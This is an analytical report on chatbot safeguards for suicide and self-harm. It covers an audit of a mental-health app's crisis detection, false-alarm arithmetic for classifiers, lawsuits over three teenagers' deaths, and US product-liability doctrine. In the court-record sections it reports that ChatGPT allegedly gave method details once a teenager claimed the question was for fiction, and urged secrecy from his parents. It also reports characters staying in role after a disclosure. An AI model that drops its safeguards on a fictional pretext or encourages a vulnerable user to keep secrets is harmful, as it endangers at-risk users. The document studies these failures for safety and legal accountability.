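| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources from either safeguard | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The team's headline failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. That rate is too low, because the denominator includes 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In their methods, the researchers define the failure rate as a share of the conversations that clinicians confirmed, which would give 3 of 80, or 3.75%. But that rate is too high, because the denominator leaves out every conversation that the classifier caught. If all 456 were genuine, the rate would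 be 3 of 536, or about 0.6%.

The same numbers show why a second safeguard is useful. Even if all 456 of its detections were correct, the classifier missed 80 of 536 genuine cases, or about 15%. Ash itself supplied crisis resources in 77 of those 80. In one case that few people writing a test script would think of, a user had invented a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the strength of the urge. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier didn't flag the message, but Ash recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources.

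The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation as the conversation ended. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact another person but gave no helpline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning crisis resources, and the user later left feedback saying that the urge to self-harm had gone away. By that account the conversation helped, though the researchers quote no user's account of the other two failures. Conversely, a cold or clumsy reply would count as a success in the audit if it contained a helpline number.

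The psychologists would not see a conversation that the automated judge had missed, so the team also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without the automated labels. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. From this, the researchers calculate that failures make up at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sample contained any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% overall would mean that half of the users at risk received no crisis resources, and six conversations are too few to rule that out.

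### How far the tests predicted real use

The researchers ran Ash through four published tests as well as the audit, but they did not calculate how well the test results predicted the audit results. Ash did well on both. It gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's self-harm prompts, and to 10% when the user added an innocent-sounding reason. Because the agreement involves only one chatbot, it is weak evidence that the tests predict how a chatbot performs with real users. To find out, researchers would need to audit several chatbots and check whether the ones with the worst test scores also failed real users most often.

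The tests and the audit also measured different failures. The tests mostly checked for dangerous information in the answer, while the audit checked for missing crisis resources. An answer that gave dangerous information followed by a helpline number would fail the tests but pass the audit.

Two of the four tests could not have predicted much, because Ash and nearly all the general models scored close to 100% on them. The 30 questions from McBain's group do separate the models, but different teams don't always get the same results with them. Stamatis and her colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash never answered the high-risk questions directly, while Cantor's team found that a preview version of the same model did so 65% of the time. Both teams used the API. Differences in version, settings and grading may all have contributed, but a test that can produce both results doesn't reliably predict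 what a real user will get.

The psychologists in the audit agreed on 97% of the conversations they labelled, against 71% to 77% for the clinicians in OpenAI's reviews. The psychologists had an easier task. They decided whether a conversation contained self-harm or suicidal thoughts and whether the user had received crisis resources, while OpenAI's clinicians decided whether an answer was good. Companies can therefore measure fairly reliably how often they provide a helpline number, but measuring whether they respond well is much harder.

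### Why most alerts could be wrong

Even an accurate classifier will produce many false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, are at risk, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,425 people and miss 75, but it would also wrongly flag 9,985 of the other 998,500 users. Only about one in eight of its 11,410 flags would be right.

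The 95% and 1% are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of ChatGPT. A system that wrongly flagged 1% of users would flag more than 1.1% in total, so OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% must come from a more selective system or a corrected count. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

Catching more of the people at risk barely changes the result. With the same rate of false alarms, a classifier that caught all 1,500 would still be right only 13% of the time. Reducing false alarms or looking at a group with a higher rate of risk makes a much bigger difference:

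| Users at risk | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15% | 1% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 1,425 | About 1,000 | 59% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

In the Ash audit's random sample of 600 conversations, the judge flagged 11 and was right about 6. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of the conversations that contained no risk. If it made errors at the same rate among a million ChatGPT users, of whom 0.15% were at risk, only about 15% of its flags would be right. A classifier that works acceptably in a mental health app could therefore produce mostly false alarms in a general assistant.

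If a flag only triggers a banner with a helpline number, seven unnecessary banners for each necessary one may be acceptable. If every flag sent an email to a parent, seven out of eight emails in the first example would concern a teenager who wasn't at risk in the sense the classifier was meant to detect. Some of those teenagers might still be miserable and welcome the attention, but others might learn that writing a sad poem can lead their parents to question them.

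Human review can remove many of the false alarms. If reviewers dismissed 90% of the wrong flags and kept 95% of the right ones (again, assumed rates), about 1,350 correct alerts and 1,000 wrong ones would remain, so 58% would be right. But the number of people at risk who were missed would roughly double, from 75 to about 146, and the other people at risk would have to wait for a reviewer.

Flagged conversations can also overwhelm reviewers. In September, the Ash team sent psychologists every conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of four readings and the classifier had not flagged. Only 16% of these contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The psychologists could not keep up, so in December the team required three flags out of four, and the share rose to 51%. Ash's sample was 10,000 conversations a month, far fewer than ChatGPT handles.

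A company needs to be far more certain before it involves the police, because an unexpected visit from officers can frighten a family and discourage a teenager from confiding in anyone. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, but it left that option open for teenagers when it launched parental controls the next month. If a company called the police only in the clearest cases, it would miss more of the teenagers who disclose indirectly, and a classifier that underestimates severity would also miss some obvious cases.

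## Court records of teenagers who died

Company figures cover millions of conversations but reveal almost none of what people wrote. Lawsuits quote one teenager's chats over weeks or months. Like a medical case report, which describes a single patient closely so that other doctors can watch for the same problem, a lawsuit can reveal a danger nobody was testing for, but not how common it is. Its account of the case also comes from a lawyer for one side.

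The three teenagers below all died by suicide, which rarely has a single cause. Their cases are worth comparing because one involves a companion chatbot and the other two involve ChatGPT a year apart, before and after OpenAI added most of its protections for teenagers. Other families have also sued. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes a suit by the father of Amaurie Lacey, who died at 17.

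### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises her account. The judge assumed the account was true only for the purpose of deciding whether the case could go ahead. Garcia later settled, so it was never tested at trial.

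Much of Garcia's account concerns the app's design. Characters stuttered to seem nervous and typed fillers such as "Uhm". Before a reply appeared, the app showed the dots that messaging services use when a person is typing. Many characters insisted they were real people when asked. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Garcia also objects that it did not confirm users' ages or give them a way to report harmful content.

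A 14-year-old can fall in love with a chatbot even when he knows it is software. Sewell wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one character and felt he had fallen in love with her. Google employees had foreseen something like this. When Character.AI's founders were working on an earlier conversational model at Google, colleagues warned that users might read too much meaning into its text, and Google declined to release it.

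Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also to a teacher character and one presented as a licensed therapist. He used personas, invented identities that affect how characters respond to a user, so he was writing as a character as well as himself. Some of the exchanges Garcia highlights were romantic or sexual.

In one exchange, Sewell made what looks like a disclosure. He wrote that his world was cruel and that he meant nothing in it, but that he would keep living so that he could get back to the character. He also asked the character not to hurt herself. The character promised, then asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women. A schoolboy who writes this should be asked whether he is safe, even if the same lines would suit separated lovers in a romance.

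The excerpt begins with Sewell saying he won't do something, so the character may have asked him before this not to hurt himself. If so, the chatbot discouraged self-harm, but it did so in character, and the reason it gave him to stay alive was a relationship with someone who didn't exist. A crisis counsellor would try to connect him with people who could come to the house.

The adults around him noticed that he was unwell. He withdrew to his bedroom, left the basketball team and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media for his troubles. On 23 February 2024, his parents confiscated his phone, intending to keep it until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and, shortly before he died, messaged the character, which answered in role.

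### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI offered its sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, describes how his conversations changed.

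At first he asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemical symbols, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. He also asked which degree would help him become a doctor, and used ChatGPT to study the rules for teenage drivers. By late autumn he was asking why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad. He said his grandmother and dog had died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. According to the family, it did not suggest talking to a professional.

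In December he wrote that when his anxiety was bad, he found the thought of suicide calming. The reply, as his parents' lawyers quote it, was warm and included reassurance that he was not alone, but it also treated the thought as a common source of comfort. Clinical guidance begins with asking whether the person is in danger, and the reply contained no such question.

The family alleges that from January ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources attached. When he told it about several attempts in March and April, it sometimes suggested medical attention. But after he had a difficult talk with his mother, it allegedly advised him against telling her about this kind of pain. When he considered leaving a sign for someone at home to find, so that they would stop him, it allegedly urged him not to. If the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT proposed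 secrecy, which crisis counsellors learn never even to promise.

In March, after answering a question about methods, ChatGPT offered to help Adam with realism if he was asking for a piece of writing, and added that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked a more specific question, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave crisis resources, but it answered in detail after he said the question was for fiction. The lawyers date a suicide attempt to within a day of this exchange.

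The family argues that ChatGPT taught Adam how to get past its safeguards. "Taught" may be too strong, since the offer could have been a clumsy attempt to find out why he was asking. But ChatGPT then accepted his explanation, although he had been writing to it about suicide for months.

### Rules that changed and flags that did nothing

The family blames OpenAI's written rules as well as the model. From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024, days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI instead told ChatGPT to let users feel heard and never to change the subject or leave the conversation. In February 2025, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked ChatGPT to take extra care in risky situations.

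The May 2024 rule is closer to good practice than the family acknowledges, because crisis counsellors also try to stay in the conversation. But counsellors ask about danger and don't answer questions about methods. The family also says that the rules required ChatGPT to assume users had good intentions and not to ask them to clarify those intentions. A chatbot that followed both instructions would have trouble telling whether a user was researching a novel or was a boy in danger.

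Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and his messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. His parents link this to the February rule change. But he was also getting worse in those weeks, which may have led him to write more. As with surveys, it is hard to tell whether chatbot use worsened his distress or his distress increased his use.

Edelson PC reports that a classifier flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's saved memory included his age. Yet the family says OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation, although they routinely stop requests for copyrighted text. The last image he uploaded, which showed preparations for suicide, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

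The 377 flags are weaker evidence than they seem. Adam and ChatGPT were eventually exchanging over 650 messages a day, so 20 flags a week would be about 1% of what he wrote. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate could flag a heavy user that often even if he were well. The 23 high-confidence flags are much harder to dismiss as false alarms. A reviewer who read only those messages would probably have seen that he was in danger.

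The lawyers attribute the scores to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. The scores are therefore good evidence of what the software could detect, but they don't prove that anyone at OpenAI saw them. The lawyers also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, but ChatGPT's total includes every time it offered a suicide helpline.

The family's lawyers also point to OpenAI's own tests. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts. The score fell to 73.5% when the company later tested it in conversations of several turns, which were far closer to how Adam used it.

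### OpenAI's answer

In court in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents' own filing supports the second point, quoting him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

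OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that these terms require teenagers to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass safeguards or use ChatGPT for self-harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company also claims that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings.

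The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how much ChatGPT's crisis referrals were worth. The family accepts that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources but calls them perfunctory. OpenAI says that Adam worked around the filters, which concedes that a 16-year-old could. Its count of referrals covers about nine months of use and thousands of chats, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes gave a referral along with the information he had asked for. If so, it's hard to call those referrals a safeguard that worked.

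His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT, but they don't show that ChatGPT made no difference. The safeguards were meant to protect teenagers with that kind of history.

Both sides also use his messages as evidence of how isolated he was. The family quotes one in which he told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his attempts. OpenAI points to others in which he described repeatedly reaching out to people, including some he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Both accounts could be true if he had told people he was unhappy but not that he had tried to end his life. The chats record only what he typed, so they can't confirm what he told anyone else.

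### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Rabieh, Lebanon, died in April 2026, a year after Adam. By then, OpenAI had introduced parental controls and principles for users under 18. His father, Charbel Habib, sued the company in San Francisco in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family alongside the Social Media Victims Law Center, says Mathias was at the top of his class and had no history of mental health problems.

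The teenager had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suit alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT began to play the role of a philosophy mentor, raise dark ideas he had not asked about and romanticise death.

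His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026) that the chats made Mathias believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. He also counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. That count is weak evidence of harm, because eudaimonia is the Greek word for a life well lived, and a good teacher might use it with a boy who was reading about Stoicism. The serious allegation is that ChatGPT led Mathias to see life as suffering and death as freedom. Testing it would require reading the conversations in sequence to see which ideas came from Mathias and whether the chatbot ever challenged them.

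The allegation fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that philosophical conversations can cause persona drift. Mathias's chats, as the family describes them, had no fictional frame. But a mentor is still a role, and it encourages a teenager to trust its advice on how to live.

The suit alleges that in late March 2026 Mathias told ChatGPT he was having suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should end his life. The family objects that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services. They also say it failed to act although it knew he was a minor, according to *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*, a report by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI.

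Ending the conversation would have left him alone with the thought, which clinical guidance advises against. A company on another continent would have had difficulty alerting the emergency services. Even a helpline number has to suit the country, since the 988 crisis line serves the United States and someone in Lebanon needs a local service. His parents were the nearest help, and he died several weeks after the disclosure, so even a slow alert might have reached them in time. But parental alerts depend on linked accounts, and Charbel Habib told The San Francisco Focal that the family had never worried about the technology.

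Tech Justice Law says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for the death. That finding doesn't rule out earlier troubles. A boy with no known history may have kept them to himself, as some teenagers in the study by Spears and her colleagues did.

### Where the safeguards failed

| | Sewell Setzer | Adam Raine | Mathias Habib |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | Character.AI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
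| Setting | Romance with fictional characters | Homework, then confiding, with a fictional purpose at one point | Philosophy |
| Alleged failure | No age check or reporting route, and a character that stayed in role | Referrals and flags that did not stop dangerous answers | No alert or other escalation after a disclosure |
| What adults knew | Parents and a therapist knew he was unwell, but the therapist didn't know about the app | Parents found the chats after his death | The family thought ChatGPT was safe |

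According to Garcia, the main safeguards were absent in Sewell's case. An age check might have kept him off the app or put him in a safer version. A button for reporting harmful content would probably have done less, because he was in love with the character and had little reason to report her. A helpline banner would have needed a classifier that could recognise a self-harm disclosure during a love scene.

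The safeguards in Adam's case worked to a limited extent. ChatGPT's referrals reached him, but he carried on, which fits the earlier interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. The classifier's flags seem to have reached nobody who would act on them. This is a different kind of failure, because a flag is useless unless the company has decided how to respond to it.

ChatGPT's safeguards also weakened over time. In the March exchange they failed within a few messages, and over the months the chatbot allegedly went from explaining emotional numbness to discussing his plans. This pattern fits what OpenAI admitted on the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations. That explanation fits Mathias's case less well, because his father describes a few conversations over three months. If he is right, a fix for very long chats might not have helped Mathias.

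### What a lawsuit leaves out

If the quotations are authentic, they prove that a chatbot gave a particular answer to a real child, which a scripted test with an invented teenager cannot do. Court records can also show when each message arrived, what the company's software stored and which rules were in force. The records still need checking. For example, the Florida order gives 2025 as the year of Sewell's death, but its case number shows that his mother sued in 2024.

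The selection of excerpts is a bigger problem. In the exchange about the fictional purpose, Adam's lawyers quote the harmful reply but only briefly summarize, in brackets, the earlier one, in which ChatGPT resisted and offered crisis resources. OpenAI says the family's excerpts need more context, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says these cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling. That is a fair reason to keep Adam's conversations from the public, but with the transcripts sealed, outsiders can't check how prominent the 100 referrals were or what ChatGPT wrote after them.

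Even a complete transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager in the same distress might have told a parent sooner, or might have found the same information through a search engine and told nobody. A transcript also contains little about sleep, school, medication or arguments at home unless the teenager mentioned them.

The cases also can't be turned into a rate. *Order Re* (Murphy, 2026), a California judge's ruling, coordinated Adam's suit with others against OpenAI in February, and the group had grown to 33 by December. Some of those plaintiffs are adults who survived. Dividing the number of suits by OpenAI's estimate of users who show signs of suicidal intent would be meaningless, because nobody sues over a conversation that helped, such as one that persuaded a girl to wake her mother. The suits also leave out some harm. Adam's parents learned about his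 chats only because they searched his devices, and a family that never looks, or can't unlock the phone, has no such evidence to bring to a lawyer.

Researchers could learn much more if courts or companies gave them confidential access to whole transcripts. They could compare the chats of teenagers who died with those of teenagers who disclosed similar thoughts and survived, with clinicians reading the chats without knowing which teenagers had died. If chatbots gave dangerous answers or discouraged confiding in parents much more often in the first group, that would be a reason to suspect that the replies contributed to the deaths, though it would not be proof, because teenagers in greater danger may also press harder for such answers.

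## How product liability applies to a chatbot used by a minor

In a US civil court, a family suing over a teenager's death generally has to persuade a jury that each part of its claim is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard of proof than a researcher's. For a strict product liability claim, the family must show that the chatbot is a product, that it had a defect or lacked a warning, that this flaw caused the death, and that the family suffered a loss the law compensates. A negligence claim doesn't require the chatbot to be a product, but the family must show that the company had a duty to take care and breached it.

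Families usually sue for both strict liability and negligence. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, Adam Raine's parents make both claims over ChatGPT's design and both again over missing warnings. If a judge decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, the parents lose the strict liability claims but can continue with negligence.

| Claim | Must the chatbot be a product? | Must the company have been careless? | Central question |
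| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability, design defect | Yes | No | Was the design unsafe? |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | Yes | No, but the risk must have been known or knowable | Would a proper warning have prevented the harm? |
| Negligence | No | Yes | Would a reasonably careful company have acted differently? |

Loss is the easiest part of a claim to prove when a child has died. The Raines are suing for their own losses, such as their son's companionship, and, as his successors, on claims he could have brought had he lived. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of lecture slides from George Mason University, notes that courts have awarded punitive damages in some product cases. That gives companies another reason to argue that their chatbots are not products.

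### What the judge decided in Garcia

The most closely studied ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued an order deciding the defendants' motions to dismiss. A defendant who files such a motion argues that the suit should fail even if everything it alleges is true. Conway therefore accepted Garcia's factual allegations, drew reasonable inferences in her favour and considered only whether her claims were plausible. She did not decide whether Character.AI was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

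Conway first had to decide whether the app was a product. The legal text Florida follows gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. Courts generally refuse to treat words, images and ideas as products. In one case Conway cited, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the alleged harm came from its ideas. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed the app had distracted the driver.

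Garcia objected to the app's content, specifically what the characters wrote about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not check ages, had no way to report a character, did not let users exclude indecent material and gave characters human mannerisms. Conway treated these features as design choices. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it.

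This distinction is clear for an age check but much less clear for the conversation itself. A character's stutter is a design choice on Conway's list, but the user sees it as text. Similarly, developers can train a model to agree with everything a user writes, but this tendency appears only in its answers. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If later judges read that reasoning broadly, almost any harmful sentence could support a product claim. A narrow reading might require a family to prove that the missing age check, and not the conversation, led to the death.

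The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men who couldn't legally buy beer. But she held that the company still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. The defendants had compared it to characters in video games and people on social media without explaining which similarities mattered. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave decisions to a language model. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

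Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, summarised the ruling as establishing that the chatbot's outputs are not protected speech. That overstates the ruling, because Judge Conway left the company free to make a better argument later.

For the negligence claim, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed a duty. In Florida, a defendant usually has no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless it has taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia argued that the company's control over the app was enough, but Conway noted that she had cited no authority for this. Conway instead found a duty on the principle that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they are in a position to control it. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app. On this reasoning, a chatbot company's duty comes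 from putting something risky on the market, so a family doesn't have to show that the company took charge of a child's welfare as a therapist would.

Sewell's age mattered directly to another negligence claim, which relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under 16. Conway let the claim proceed, largely because neither side had properly argued whether the chats met that description.

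The defendants wanted Garcia to show that she had monitored her son's technology or habitually read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority that required this at such an early stage. Garcia only had to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger. At trial, she would have had to prove it, and the defendants could have questioned her about every other app she had allowed. A missing warning did not cause the death if the parent would have ignored it or already knew of the risk.

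### The claims against Google and the one that failed

Garcia also sued Google, on two theories that Conway allowed. The first is that Google is liable as the maker of a component. A company that supplies a part can be liable if the part is defective, or if the company plays a substantial role in building the part into a product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to Character.AI's model and supplied computing services without which the app could not have existed. The second is that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Conway thought Google's internal research into the dangers of its own models could support an inference that it knew. She also noted that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies, unlike a platform that offers everyone the same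 account.

In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson strongly disagreed with the ruling, saying that Google and Character.AI were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the court could not consider evidence of any corrective measures Google took after its staff raised concerns in 2021. The same limit applies to every defendant at this stage. If other courts adopt the component theory, it could matter well beyond Google. A company that supplies a model to a children's game, for example, could face a claim over the game's safeguards, but only if it had a substantial part in the integration or the model itself was defective.

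Conway dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Under Florida law, this claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and Sewell interacted with the app only through a screen. The conduct must also target the person suing, or take place in front of her if it targets her child. The alleged conduct targeted Sewell, and his mother was not present.

A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that in July 2025 the court also refused to certify an early appeal. A settlement reported in January 2026 ended the case without a judgment on the merits, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling doesn't bind the California judges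 hearing the cases against OpenAI, but they can follow it if they find it persuasive.

### California's two tests for a defective design

California's Supreme Court set out two tests for a design defect in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a family can win under either.

The consumer expectations test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the test to cases that jurors can judge from ordinary experience. For example, jurors could apply it to a car that explodes at a traffic light, but not to the way a car's frame bends in a particular kind of crash, because few people know how the frame should bend.

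The other test weighs risks against benefits. The family must first show that the design caused the harm. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps the family considerably, because the company holds most of the technical evidence. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had.

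Suppose a 15-year-old girl spends six weeks writing a novel with a chatbot. Her heroine stops answering her friends, gives away her guitar and wonders how long people would remember her. The company's classifier scores each message separately, and no message scores high enough to be flagged. Nothing else triggers a change of course, so the chatbot keeps writing the next scene. The girl's family later claims that the system is defective because it checks only single messages.

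Under the consumer expectations test, her parents could argue that people expect a chatbot that has followed a story for six weeks to notice what an English teacher would notice. They could add that a product popular with teenagers should meet the expectations of ordinary teenagers and their parents. The company would reply that people have no settled expectation about how software should monitor fiction, and that many writers would expect it not to. It would also cite *Soule* and argue that classifier design is too technical for jurors to judge from experience. The company probably has the better argument on this defect. A family would do better under this test if a chatbot had given dangerous details to a user it knew to be a child, because jurors would need no technical knowledge to see what is wrong with that.

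The family has a stronger case if the court weighs the product's risks against its benefits. The possible harm is death. The danger in any one conversation is very low, but OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent makes it hard to call the risk remote. The company also can't easily claim that it could not have foreseen the failure once its own tests showed that answers got worse over several turns, as tests of GPT-4o did. The dispute would therefore mostly be about whether the company could have built something safer at a reasonable cost.

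### What a safer design would cost

The obvious alternative is a classifier that reads a stretch of the conversation. If messages average 40 words, checking ten of them separately means processing 400 words. Rereading the last 50 messages after every tenth one means processing 2,000, or five times as many. These figures are only illustrative, but computing costs would probably be a weak excuse for not using such a classifier, since a small one costs far less to run than the chatbot itself.

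False alarms are a more serious drawback, since a classifier sensitive enough to flag the girl will also flag many teenagers who are writing sad novels. Some may stop writing about painful subjects if they learn that software monitors what they write. A false alarm does the least harm if the chatbot only pauses the story to ask whether any of it is true of the writer, and the most if the company contacts her parents.

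The family needs to propose one design that is both reasonable to require and likely to have made a difference. In court, the family would probably propose the gentlest version of the safeguard, while the company would attack the most intrusive one. But the gentlest version makes causation harder to prove. A question or a helpline banner is cheap, but the company can argue that the girl would have ignored it. A phone call to her mother is more likely to have changed what happened that evening, but it is more expensive and intrusive.

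ChatGPT's safety summaries, which carry signs of danger from one chat to the next, date from 2026, a year after Adam Raine's death, so the family in a case like his would have to show that something comparable was feasible in 2024 or early 2025. It would be easier to show that a company could have checked a block of messages together, because models could already read long texts by then. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court allowed juries in strict liability cases to hear about improvements that a maker introduced after an injury. A company's newer safeguards could therefore become evidence about its older product. The court reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product unsafe, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep such evidence out.

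The National Law Review article also objects that a language model may not fit design defect law at all. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that a person specifically programs what ordinary software does, but that developers cannot precisely explain why a generative model chooses particular words. A family would struggle to trace a bad sentence to a bad engineering decision. In the example of the novel, however, the family doesn't have to, because people chose to score messages one at a time and could have chosen differently. The model's unpredictability is also a reason for the company to add a check outside the model. The objection is much stronger against a claim that the model should have written a different scene.

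The same girl's parents could also bring a failure-to-warn claim. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Before then, a family would have to prove that the company knew of the risk or could have known. Afterwards, OpenAI could say it had told the public, and the family could reply that few parents read the company's blog. The warning would also have to reach someone who could act on it. A notice inside the app might be enough for an adult user, but a 15-year-old could dismiss it without her parents seeing it.

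### Whether a chatbot is a service, and whether its words are speech

OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". Strict liability generally covers products and not services, so this defence, if successful, would remove the strict liability claims. The defence has some support because courts have typically viewed software as a service. In a suit filed in March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life also treats OpenAI as a service provider. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, the insurer accuses ChatGPT of practising law without a licence, after an individual used it to conduct a case without a lawyer.

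Families reply that ChatGPT is designed for a mass market and that they are suing over features OpenAI chose for everyone. Conway accepted a version of this argument, as did a federal judge in California who was hearing claims about social media addiction and asked whether each disputed feature resembled a physical product. Assessing each feature separately is more convincing than applying a single label to the whole app. A lawyer's advice is a service because a professional exercises judgment for one client, while an account system without an age check treats every 13-year-old the same way.

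The user's age doesn't determine whether something is a product. But one purpose of strict liability is to protect people who can't judge a product's hidden dangers themselves, and that applies especially to children.

The speech defence could defeat much more of a family's case. Calvert (2026) argues in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. If courts agree, most injury claims, including negligence, would probably fail unless the output met the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. FIRE, a US free speech group, takes a similar view in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. It calls Conway's analysis cursory and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

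In her reply, as described in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia argued that checking ages and filtering obscene material would not change what the company claimed to be expressing. She also argued that even if the output was speech, the court should apply intermediate scrutiny, a test that allows some restrictions on speech when the government has an important enough reason.

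Even if families accept that chatbots produce speech, the girl's novel could still support a claim about monitoring, though not one about its plot. A court could require a second classifier to read the novel without forbidding the chatbot to write any particular sentence. Holding the company liable because the chatbot wrote a sad scene would come much closer to punishing fiction.

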